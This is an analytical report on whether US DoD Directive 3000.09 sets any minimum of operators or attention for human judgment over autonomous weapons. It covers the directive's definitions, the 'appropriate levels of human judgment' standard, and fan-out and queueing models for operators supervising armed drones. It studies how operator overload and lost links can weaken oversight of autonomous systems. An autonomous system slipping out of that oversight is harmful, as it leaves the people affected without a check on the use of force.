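# Does DoD Directive 3000.09 set a minimum of staff or attention for human judgment over force?

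## What the directive is, and what a staffing floor would look like

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which covers missiles, drones, guns and defensive systems that do some of the work of finding, choosing or striking a target by themselves. Its best-known requirement is that these weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What this requires depends heavily on the meaning of "appropriate". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though news reports have often suggested that it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, corrects this error.

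One person can supervise several armed drones at once. Each added drone reduces the number of operators the military needs, but leaves the person supervising it less time for the others. The usual shorthand is the operator-to-system ratio, written 1:4 when one operator supervises four weapons. A department that promises human judgment over force could also promise a minimum of people or attention. Whether the Department of Defense has done so in Directive 3000.09 depends on what each clause says and what kind of rule it is.

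### Dates, legal force and scope

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which took effect on 21 November 2012. An administrative amendment of 8 May 2017 updated only office titles and the list of references. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the full reissue, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which cancelled the 2012 text and took effect on 25 January 2023. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the 2023 version as the latest. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new one, but none had become public by 2 December 2026, so this report examines the 2023 text.

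A DoD directive is an internal order of the Defense Department, which adopted "Department of War" (DoW) as a secondary name in September 2025. *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets out the current hierarchy of the department's orders. A directive establishes policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority. It contains no procedures, which belong in lower-level instructions and manuals. Apart from the charters of individual offices, directives cover subjects that need direct oversight by the secretary or deputy secretary. Only those two officials may approve a directive. Documents still labeled "DoD directive" remain valid.

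Directive 3000.09 binds the whole department: the secretary's office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies. It does not bind anyone outside the department, which has to publish a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations when it wants to direct the public or another government agency. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, similarly explains in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the directive, at its core, gives the department's own components guidance on what they must do about autonomy in weapons.

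The department would normally put crew tables in a manual, so their absence from a directive proves little about the department's rules as a whole. Still, the 2023 directive had room for a sentence about operators and ratios. It runs to 24 pages, twice the length that the 2026 rules allow for a new directive of this type, and includes a flow chart, a checklist for reviewers and a membership list for a working group.

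The directive covers the design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not the force they apply is lethal. It excludes several things:

- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without people on board
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example by laser or wire
- mines and unexploded ordnance
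- autonomous systems that are not weapons

The exclusion of unarmed platforms matters most for crew numbers. Scharre notes that an unarmed surveillance drone falls outside the policy. A unit could put one person in charge of fifty such drones and use their images to choose targets for other weapons, and the directive would not cover the drones themselves.

### Three categories of weapon

The directive's glossary sorts weapons by what the operator does, and the sophistication of the software plays no part in the sorting.

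A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a "fire and forget" guided missile, which steers itself to a target that a person has picked. The weapon may also find and track possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. A "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a certain model.

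In the directive's glossary, an autonomous weapon system is one that can choose and attack targets after activation with no more input from an operator. A drone that flies to an assigned area, searches for air-defense radars and dives on whichever one it finds meets this definition, because the person who launched it chose the type of target and the area but not the specific radar.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. Scharre's example is Aegis, the combat system on US Navy warships. Aegis has several modes with different degrees of autonomy, and in a supervised autonomous mode it can engage incoming missiles while sailors watch and can stop it.

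People in the field often call these arrangements human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "out of the loop" (autonomous) and "on the loop" (operator-supervised). None of the definitions sets a ratio of operators to systems. The Department of Defense defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so a person who operates twenty also fits the definition. The 2023 edition added platforms to the 2012 definition, which mentioned only a weapon system.

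The categories differ in how much work they create. With a semi-autonomous weapon, someone must select every target or target group, so the work grows with the number of targets, though the glossary sets no pace for it. With a supervised autonomous weapon, the operator may have nothing to do for hours and then need to stop several engagements within a minute.

### Staffing floors, workload limits and outcome standards

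A staffing floor sets the minimum number of people who must be present for a system to be used. A workload limit caps how much one person may supervise or decide, or for how long. An outcome standard specifies a result and leaves open how to achieve it, including how many people to use.

A staffing floor sets a minimum number of operators, such as two, while a workload limit sets a maximum number of drones per operator, such as four. With 20 drones in the air, a floor of two operators for the whole operation still allows each to supervise ten drones, whereas a limit of four drones per operator requires at least five operators. A floor controls the ratio of drones to operators only if it sets a minimum number of operators per weapon.

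An outcome standard can be exact. The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires that, if the high explosive in a warhead detonates at any single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million. Engineers may meet that limit by any means that does not rely on a separate safing device. Directive 3000.09's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also an outcome standard, but it has no such figure.

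The same nuclear manual contains the two-person rule, the best-known staffing floor in the US military. At least two authorized people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon or with certain components that each service designates. Both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task and must know the safety and security requirements that apply. The rule therefore secures a specific kind of attention, in which one competent person checks another.

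The rule directly above the staffing floor in the manual instead requires units to limit the total number of people to the minimum that the operation needs. Without the floor, a commander could argue that a simple task needs only one person.

The two-person requirement has exceptions. A safety rule written for a particular weapon system can authorize a lone person, and the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment approves those rules. The services may add stricter requirements but may not change the rules on their own. Units may also deviate from the rules in an emergency, but even then they may not use a nuclear weapon without a valid order. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for Long Term Storage and Maintenance Operations for Nuclear Weapons* (2024) repeats the two-person requirement and adds that its safety rules apply even during war. But its definition of an emergency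 includes a personnel shortage that results from combat and demands immediate action. A commander who deviates from a specific safety rule must report it as soon as practical.

The rule is very probably still in force in 2026. The manual's last known amendment was in May 2021, but a higher-level Department of Defense (2024) instruction, issued that December, still directs the services to follow the manual when they write nuclear safety rules. The Air Force text that repeats the requirement is from the same month.

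Civil aviation has a rule that limits how many drones one person can handle at once. *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), Part 107 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars anyone from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one drone at a time (section 107.35). The rule covers civil drones under 55 pounds and doesn't apply to armed military aircraft, but it shows that a regulator can write a staffing ratio into law in a single sentence.

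The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may waive the limit of one drone per person at a time, which was in force on 10 June 2026. An applicant has to describe the proposed operation completely and justify the conclusion that it would be safe, and the FAA may attach conditions. The burden of proof therefore falls on the operator who wants a higher ratio. A pilot may also depart from any rule in Part 107 as far as an in-flight emergency requires.

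Crew duty limits restrict how long people work but not how many aircraft they fly. The long-standing Air Force norm is at least 12 hours off duty before a flying duty period begins, and other rules limit the length of that period. These rules also apply to people who fly aircraft from the ground. The U.S. Air Force manual for the RQ-4, a large unarmed surveillance drone, has separate sections on crew rest, flight duty periods and fatigue management.

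Air Force rules normally use a tier system for waivers. A code from T-0 to T-3 after each requirement shows the level of authority that may waive it, and requests go up the chain of command. The Air Force's general flying manual, *Flight Operations* (10 January 2022), uses these codes. Duty-hour rules of some kind almost certainly remain in force in 2026, though the exact hours may have changed. Such a change would matter little for the ratio of drones to operators, because a well-rested operator can still have far too many drones to watch.

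### A word search of the two texts

Neither the 2012 directive nor its 2023 successor contains the words "staffing", "manning", "workload", "fatigue" or "ratio". If either set a staffing floor or a workload limit in plain terms, at least some of those words should appear.

Only a few passages use words that might suggest a minimum of staff or attention. The 2012 version uses "manned" and "unmanned" only to describe platforms and installations, and the 2023 version replaced both words with phrases about onboard personnel and remote operation. Both versions mention "units and staffs" in a provision on collective training. The 2023 text uses "attention" twice, but neither use refers to an operator's attention. One requires officials who oversee testing standards to pay "particular attention" to the risk of unintended engagements, and the other is in the mailing instructions for review requests.

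The 2023 text also uses "workforce" to refer to the personnel who test autonomous weapons, and it requires a senior official to develop certification, talent management and courses for them. It has no matching provision about having enough people to operate the weapons. Its only rule on who may fill a post covers the directive's own working group, whose members must be active-duty service members or full-time or permanent part-time federal civilian employees.

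The directive's list of references supports the same conclusion. It includes department documents on training, the law of war, acquisition, testing and cybersecurity, but none devoted to manpower or to human systems integration, the branch of defense acquisition that plans crew size, workload, training and the design of controls together.

The word search rules out an explicit number, but a clause can restrict crew ratios without using any of the words searched for. The glossary's definition of "failure" lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among its causes, and other clauses require the services to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. If an operator fails to notice that one drone has selected the wrong target because he is also watching nineteen others, that might well count as a failure. Whether such a clause would stop anyone from assigning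 more drones to each operator depends on who has to apply it, and when.

### A test case: from four drones to twenty

The same hypothetical example can be used to test every clause. A unit that flies armed drones plans to increase the number each operator supervises from four to twenty. The software, mission, kinds of target and area of operations stay the same. With 20 drones in the air, the unit would need one operator instead of five.

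Some invented figures show how this could affect the operator's workload. Suppose that each drone needs a human decision once every ten minutes on average, and that a careful decision takes 40 seconds. Four drones then require 160 seconds of work every ten minutes, which leaves the operator time to watch for trouble. Twenty drones require 800 seconds of work in the same 600 seconds. The operator must decide faster, skip some decisions or let them queue, even if no two drones ever need a decision at the same moment. Better software might reduce the workload, but the case assumes no new software.

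The case assumes that only the ratio changes because, when the department changes a weapon's algorithms or sends it against new targets, other parts of the directive may apply for reasons unrelated to the crew. The drones also have to be armed, or the directive would not cover the case.

The case has two versions. If the drones are semi-autonomous, the operator has to select each target or target group, and the danger is that the operator will hurry and approve whatever the software proposes because the next proposal is already waiting. If the drones are operator-supervised autonomous weapons, they select targets themselves, and the danger is that the operator will intervene too late or not at all. A clause might address one of these problems but not the other.

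If the department borrowed the three real rules for armed drones, each would affect the plan differently. A two-person floor for the whole operation would add a second operator and permit a ratio of 1:10. A workload limit modeled on the civil drone rule would block the plan, as it would have blocked the original 1:4 ratio, unless someone with authority granted a waiver based on a written safety case. Duty-hour limits would allow the plan as long as the operator was rested. Under an outcome standard, the result would depend on evidence of whether a person watching twenty drones can still exercise the required judgment. Someone would have to gather that evidence, and someone else would need both the duty to review it and the power to reject the plan.

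## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Paragraph 1.2.a of the directive applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it covers both versions of the twenty-drone case. Under it, these weapons must "be designed to allow commanders and operators" to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment".

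### The wording of paragraph 1.2.a

The word "designed" places the duty on the people who develop a weapon. Paragraph 2.9.a assigns that duty to the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of U.S. Special Operations Command and the directors of the defense agencies. A unit commander who receives finished drones and decides how many to give each operator is not designing them in the ordinary sense of the word.

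Paragraph 2.9.a, however, extends the duty beyond hardware and software to a weapon's employment concepts, doctrine, training, and tactics, techniques and procedures. An employment concept for an armed drone could specify how many drones one operator supervises. If it specifies twenty, the weapon has to allow appropriate judgment when one operator supervises twenty drones. The officials who review some autonomous weapons must also check the design against "the envisioned planning and employment processes". Commenting on that clause, Scharre says a weapon should be considered in the context of an intended use. But if the concept specifies four drones and a unit raises the number years later, the developers have already done what paragraph 1.2.a requires of them. Any objection would have to rest on the clauses that govern commanders.

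The verb "allow" weakens the requirement further, because a design allows judgment if a person could exercise it, whether or not anyone does. Other paragraphs require anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. For weapons that use AI, the directive also incorporates the department's 2020 ethical principles, the first of which is that personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". People using drones with AI must therefore exercise judgment, as well as have the opportunity to do so. But "appropriate" is undefined here too, so the principle doesn't establish an acceptable number of drones either.

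The 2023 directive replaced the 2012 text's "shall be designed" with "will be designed", which looked like a further weakening. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected in a joint review of the new directive that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, while "will" only suggests that something is certain to happen. An unnamed Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that the department made the change only to follow its style guide. This explanation is credible because the guide does forbid "shall".

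The phrase "commanders and operators" means that the design has to serve both groups, but the sentence doesn't divide the work between them. It concerns judgment over "the use of force" rather than over each weapon or shot, and a single decision to use force can send out many weapons.

### One decision at launch

Suppose a commander wants to destroy the radars around an enemy airfield. She studies the area, concludes that no civilian equipment there gives off similar signals, limits twenty drones to that area for forty minutes, and orders the launch. An operator activates the drones and turns to another task. Nobody watches the drones as they search for radars and dive on them.

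The commander has exercised judgment over the use of force. Whether that is enough depends on the meaning of "appropriate", but the directive's structure suggests that it can be. The directive permits autonomous weapons that nobody supervises after launch, subject to approval. If paragraph 1.2.a always required someone to exercise judgment after activation, no unsupervised weapon could comply, and the approval process for them would have little point.

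American statements at the UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons support this reading. In the US delegation's 2016 opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier explained that the relationship between human and machine extends through the whole development and employment of a weapon, not just the moment of a decision to engage. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (United States, 2020) describes a use in which the weapon selects and engages specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of when it was activated.

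The United States gives its fullest account in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the same talks. It compares an autonomous weapon that stays within an enemy headquarters complex to artillery fired at the same ground. It also cites munitions already in service, such as the HARM anti-radar missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which sense categories of targets and guide themselves to them. Gunners do not supervise such a shell in flight, and armies have long accepted that people exercise their judgment before firing it.

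But a decision made at launch can go out of date. According to the 2018 paper, an attack on an authorized target could count as an "unintended engagement" if the facts change significantly in the meantime, for example because the two sides agree to a cease-fire. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a harder example. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft found twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original decision still covers a search for each tank. The directive deals with part of this problem by requiring a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to stop or get more operator input, and a weapon that stops does not need anyone monitoring it.

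In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the United States treated monitoring a weapon in operation as optional. The submission lists it among precautions that may be feasible, along with warning civilians and changing the place or time of an attack. It adds that not everyone in a command carries out every duty under the law of war. A commander could therefore make the main judgments and leave the operator with few or none.

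Some officers have understood the policy as stricter than this. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for defenses against drones, said that department policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites his remark as an example of military leaders misreading the directive.

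### What "appropriate" means officially

In the 2018 paper, the United States calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, domains, types of warfare, operational contexts, and even functions of one weapon. The United States says less human involvement is sometimes better, citing the defensive systems Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can hit incoming missiles or other projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. It predicts that such situations will become more common as engineers improve autonomous functions.

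This explanation predates the 2023 directive, but the United States repeated it almost word for word in the 2024 submission, and the Congressional Research Service still quoted it in March 2026. Its briefing adds that judgment over force requires people to take part broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but doesn't require them to control it manually. Deciding "how" could include deciding the number of drones per operator, though the briefing doesn't mention crew numbers.

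The passage most relevant to crew numbers distinguishes judgment from control. The United States wrote that an operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon yet exercise "little, if any, judgment" if he only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes the system recommends. An overloaded operator of semi-autonomous drones could easily end up doing the same.

The same paragraph of the 2018 paper argues that automation can also improve judgment. If software takes over the basic tasks, the operator has more time to understand the wider situation. Taking control away from a person can even produce better results, as when the US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system briefly takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. The argument about time is sound as long as the operator keeps the time saved. A service could instead give the same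 operator more drones, a choice the paper doesn't discuss. If software halves the work per drone and the service doubles the number of drones, the operator has no more time than before.

### Meaningful human control

The main rival to the American phrase is "meaningful human control". According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2015), some supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons coined it to stress the importance of human control. Human Rights Watch (2020) told the Geneva talks that at least three-quarters of states had focused on human control, and called "control" a stronger and broader word than "judgment". In its later review with the Harvard clinic, it said control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to keep these weapons from causing harm.

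American officials have consistently resisted the term "meaningful human control". Meier said in 2016 that many delegations and experts found it subjective and therefore hard to understand, and that the United States shared the concern. The 2018 paper argued that a focus on control would obscure the real difficulties, and that control over a weapon is a means of complying with the law of war rather than an end in itself. In 2023 the department removed several uses of "control" from the directive, including a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The Pentagon official at the civil society briefing said that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that keeping only "judgment" was cleaner.

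The American complaint about subjectivity applies equally to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security considers both phrases ambiguous, and neither sets a number. A rule about control makes it harder to justify a commander launching twenty drones that nobody can stop, while a rule about judgment makes it harder to justify an operator who can stop or approve every drone but has no time to think about any of them. Human Rights Watch's definition of control rules out both, because it includes the mental part. The American version allows a launch that nobody can stop if the commander judged well beforehand.

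Some American critics want the department or Congress to adopt a stricter rule. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) argues that the department should adopt meaningful human control of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to set a "statutory floor on human involvement in lethal engagement decisions". Such a floor would not necessarily limit crew ratios, because one person could be involved in many decisions.

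### Why the term has no definition

Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, an article for the Arms Control Association, observed that the department left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined in both 2012 and 2023. He noted that in the years between, the requirement had allowed senior officials to insist that the United States was not building "killer robots". The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard found both versions unclear about what counts as an appropriate level. In a joint review with Human Rights Watch, it added that the directive does not make clear who will determine the level.

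The directive only partly specifies who decides whether a weapon meets the standard. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, three officials must verify that it has been met. For other weapons, the decision falls to the service or agency that develops them and to the ordinary acquisition process. The under secretary of defense for policy is responsible for issuing guidance to help implement the directive, and could use it to explain "appropriate levels of human judgment."

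Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, stressed continuity in his commentary on the new one. He wrote that the phrase had been a centerpiece of the American position at the UN and that a change to it would have been "very significant", but he did not define it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the update as director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that one aim was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand the directive in the same way. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, he called the result "not a major policy change" and said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. The update clarified other terms but left this phrase as it was. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, later tried to correct misreadings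 of the policy, under the subtitle "No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled".

These remarks defend the standard but don't address the charge that it is vague. The direct reply, given in the 2018 paper, is that the term has to be flexible because the right level varies. Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the UN had described the vagueness as deliberate, for the same reason. This is a good explanation for the lack of a single number, since a ratio that suits Phalanx would make no sense for a drone that hunts vehicles in a town. But the department could still have provided a method, by listing the factors that determine the right level or by requiring developers to record the level they chose for each weapon and why. Just Security suggests some factors, including the time available to engage, but the directive does not tie them to the word "appropriate".

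### Does a flexible standard contain a minimum?

One argument starts from the official explanation and concludes that the standard contains no minimum:

1. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon, the setting and the function.
2. In some settings that level is low, and better automation will make low levels appropriate more often.
3. A minimum is a level that applies in every setting.
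4. Therefore the standard contains no minimum.

The United States' record in Geneva gives this some support. In the 2018 paper, it opposed proposals for "minimum levels of control", arguing partly that fast-moving technology would soon make any such standard obsolete. But it objected to an international rule about control, which is not quite the same as denying that its own rule about judgment sets a minimum.

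The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because a level can vary without ever falling below a certain point. A traffic law that requires a speed "reasonable for the conditions" sets no single limit but still forbids driving at full speed through thick fog. The argument shows that there is no minimum only if the appropriate level can fall to nothing. That seems true for an operator after launch, because the directive permits weapons that nobody supervises, but it is false for the whole chain of command. The 2018 paper states that the commander must make the legal judgments that the law of war requires, including whether the targets are military and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Somebody therefore has to think about every attack, but one person can do so for an attack by any number of drones.

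The opposing argument looks for a minimum within each setting:

1. A weapon's design must allow an appropriate level of judgment.
2. If every arrangement counted as appropriate, the requirement would be empty, so some arrangements must fail it.
3. A person who approves strikes by reflex exercises little or no judgment.
4. Little or no judgment is not appropriate when the weapon relies on that person to select its targets.
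5. With enough weapons per operator, there is time only for reflex.
6. Therefore some ratios are too high for such a weapon, although the directive gives no number.

The third premise comes from the American government itself. The fourth is an inference, because the United States used the button example to distinguish judgment from control and did not state that reflexive approval breaches the directive. A defender of a high ratio could reply that the commander supplied the judgment when she planned the mission, but this reply is weak for semi-autonomous weapons. The department treats them more leniently than autonomous weapons because an operator selects the targets, and a selection made without thought is a poor reason for leniency. The fifth premise is a factual claim that somebody would have to establish for each weapon.

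The second argument is better. It implies a minimum that depends on the weapon and on how the unit plans to use it, and it is strongest when the plan relies on the operator's own decisions.

### Four drones and twenty

In the semi-autonomous version of the test case, each drone needs a decision every ten minutes, and a careful decision takes 40 seconds. An operator with twenty drones has only 30 seconds per decision, even if he does nothing else. He can handle at most 15 drones carefully (600 seconds ÷ 40 seconds). If he needs half his time to follow the wider situation, the limit drops to seven. On these figures, the second argument permits 1:4 and rules out 1:20, even though the directive sets no number.

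The result depends on the 40 seconds. If the department decided that 20 seconds were enough, twenty drones would take up 400 of the operator's 600 seconds and the plan would pass. Paragraph 1.2.a does not specify how long an appropriate decision takes. The operator might also need to make fewer decisions than the example assumes, because a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group of targets that he has selected. One decision about a formation of tanks could direct all twenty drones.

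The unit has a further defense in the word "allow." A semi-autonomous drone does not attack a target until the operator has selected it or its group, so an operator who falls behind can let targets wait. He may miss a target, but the design still allows him to think before he approves a strike. A commander may press him to keep up, but that pressure does not come from the design. This defense fails if the developers planned for 1:20 and for a pace that leaves no time to think, because the design and its employment concept would then depend on hurried approvals.

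Manufacturers already offer something close to this arrangement. Anduril, an American defense company, advertises its Altius drones as working in teams "under the command of a single human operator". Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that once a drone identifies a potential target, the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort. A single operator can make all of these decisions only if targets arrive no faster than the operator can consider them.

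The first argument is stronger in the autonomous version. The commander's decision at launch can cover twenty drones as easily as four, provided that she understands the area, the kinds of target and how the weapons are likely to behave. More drones may increase the harm from a bad decision, which a careful commander would take into account, but they don't require more operators. An implied minimum here would bar a commander from launching the drones without knowing what is in the area. It would require someone to keep watching only if the drones are operator-supervised, because operators must then be able to step in.

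## The duty to let operators step in, and what it implies about workload

The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that gives operators the ability to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A person therefore has to notice the problem, decide what to do and get a command to the weapon in time. The Department of Defense doesn't specify the amount of time or damage, but this is the closest the directive comes to a rule about how quickly an operator must be able to act.

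The passage is a definition, so it doesn't forbid anything by itself. A weapon that nobody could stop in time would count as an autonomous weapon without operator supervision. The department could still field it, but it wouldn't qualify for the exemptions from senior review that cover some operator-supervised weapons.

The word "ability" is as weak as "allow" in paragraph 1.2.a, because a working stop button might satisfy it no matter how many drones the operator supervises. But the deadline favors a stricter reading, because the button prevents damage only if the operator presses it in time, and an operator with twenty drones will usually be looking at a different one when something goes wrong.

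### Ending an engagement and informing the operator

Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) requires a weapon to stop or obtain more operator input if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area. Testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence" that all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons meet this requirement. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and required the weapon to "seek" input rather than "obtain" it. "Obtain" is a little stricter, because a weapon can seek input without getting any, although the 2012 version also required the weapon to seek input before continuing.

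Under this clause, a drone may not continue an attack just because its operator is too overloaded to respond. Developers can program the drone to end the attack every time instead of asking for input, so the clause protects people near the target without requiring anyone to be free to answer.

The interface clause, paragraph 1.2.a.(3), has a more demanding purpose: "for operators to make informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, transparent feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A control station could meet all three requirements for each of twenty drones and still show more information than one operator can take in, so the clause's purpose would not be met.

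The 2023 edition added an example of the first feature, an interface that clearly indicates which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. Developers have to list the operator's tasks to build such a display. If they also knew how often each task arises and how long it takes, they could calculate the operator's workload at any ratio, but the directive does not require them to do so.

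For weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles add a duty to build in the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This too is an engineering duty. It requires a way to stop the weapon, but does not require anyone to monitor it for unintended behavior.

### When the link fails

A drone may also get no answer because its radio link has failed. The 2012 directive required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 text contains no such rule.

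The omission has a limited effect because a semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. A drone intended to choose its own targets once the link drops has an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 text the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover any system with such a mode. Its developers would need senior approval unless another exemption applied. The 2012 rule worked in much the same way. It was one of the conditions for avoiding senior review, and a weapon that did not meet those conditions could still go to the senior officials for approval.

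The directive no longer plainly instructs engineers that a drone must not select a new target when its link becomes unreliable. The current definition depends on what developers intend a weapon to do, but the old rule also covered a drone that they never meant to act alone and that did so when its link became unreliable. Today that case falls under the general duty to minimize failures, since the glossary lists "communications degradation" among their causes. Under the same entry, minimizing means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, which is a looser standard than the old rule.

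The old rule never covered autonomous weapons, for which a lost link is more dangerous. A supervised autonomous drone can keep attacking new targets after it loses contact with its operator, while a semi-autonomous one does not. Read literally, the current definition covers this case, because it requires that operators be able to intervene even if the weapon fails, and failures include those caused by degraded communications. Operators can't send a stop command over a dead link, so developers would have to make the drone stop attacking by itself when it loses contact.

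Neither edition has a rule for when an operator is busy with other drones, though this has the same effect on a waiting drone as a broken link. Unlike a broken link, an operator looking at another screen is hard for the drone to detect.

### Fan-out: how many robots one person can serve

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, offered it as one of several ways to measure how much attention a robot demands, and used "neglect time" to measure its autonomy. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain the two quantities used to estimate fan-out. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then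 needs to bring it back up.

Suppose that a robot runs alone for its neglect time (NT) and then needs attention for its interaction time (IT). The whole cycle lasts NT + IT, and the operator can fit one interaction after another into it:

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* similarly related the number to "activity time" and interaction time. If activity time means the average interval between the moments when a robot needs its operator, the estimate is activity time divided by interaction time.

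For the test case, if a decision takes 40 seconds, this again gives a limit of 15 drones. If it takes 20 seconds, the fan-out is 30, which seems to leave a comfortable margin for the planned 20 drones.

But fan-out is an upper limit. An operator with thirty drones would have no spare time, and the drones would have to need attention exactly one at a time. Cummings and Mitchell describe the formula as one of the few attempts to predict a theoretical upper limit, and it applies to identical vehicles that work independently. Early estimates ranged from two or three operators per robot to 12 to 16 robots per operator. Cummings and colleagues linked the higher numbers of robots per operator to software that handled more of the flying, navigation and sensor work.

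More recent research suggests that even the ceiling is usually too high. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that neglect time confuses how long a robot can manage by itself with how long a person believes it can. An operator who doubts a drone checks it early and so handles fewer drones than the software would permit. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. An operator who trusts a drone too much checks it too late, which is the more dangerous mistake when the drone is armed.

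### How long a drone waits

Drones do not take turns. Two may need the operator in the same second after several minutes in which none did, and the simplest model of a queue shows what this does to waiting times. Let N be the number of drones, λ the rate at which each one requests a decision (one per 600 seconds) and μ the rate at which the operator can make decisions (one per 20 seconds). He is busy for a share of his time ρ = Nλ ÷ μ. The probability that a request waits longer than t seconds before he turns to it is:

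ρe^(−(μ − Nλ)t)

| Drones per operator | Share of time busy | Requests that wait over 30 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 4% | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 33% | 12% | 10 seconds |
| 15 | 50% | 24% | 20 seconds |
| 20 | 67% | 40% | 40 seconds |
| 25 | 83% | 65% | 100 seconds |
| 30 | 100% | queue never settles | no limit |

Increasing the number of drones from four to twenty multiplies the operator's work by five and the average wait by thirteen. Two requests in five would then wait more than half a minute, even though the operator would be free a third of the time. A manager who looked only at how busy the operator was would miss these delays.

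The same formula can produce a workload limit. If the department decided that no more than 5% of requests may wait over 30 seconds, one operator could have five drones. At 10% the limit would be eight, and at 25% it would be fifteen. So an outcome standard can limit the number of drones per operator without stating that number, provided it states a deadline and how often the operator may miss it. The directive's definition of operator supervision includes a deadline but gives no figure for it and no tolerated rate of misses, so nobody can derive a number of drones from it without first supplying both.

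The model rests on several assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random and independently of one another.
- Decision times vary widely around their average, with many short ones and a few long ones.
- The operator takes requests in order, never tires and loses no time when he switches between drones.
- A drone that is already waiting can send further requests.

Some of these assumptions make the results too pessimistic. If every decision took exactly 20 seconds, the average wait would be half as long. A real drone would probably not send a new request until it had an answer to the last one, so with thirty drones the queue could never contain more than thirty requests, though the drones would spend much of their time waiting.

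The assumption of independence errs in the other direction, and it matters more in combat because drones that fly together tend to find targets together. If they all send requests at once, the last of four waits one minute and the last of twenty waits more than six, delays that an average over a quiet hour would not show.

The formula also doesn't account for people changing their pace under pressure. An operator who sees a queue building may cut each decision from 20 seconds to ten. The waits then almost vanish from the statistics, but only because he spends less time judging each case. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

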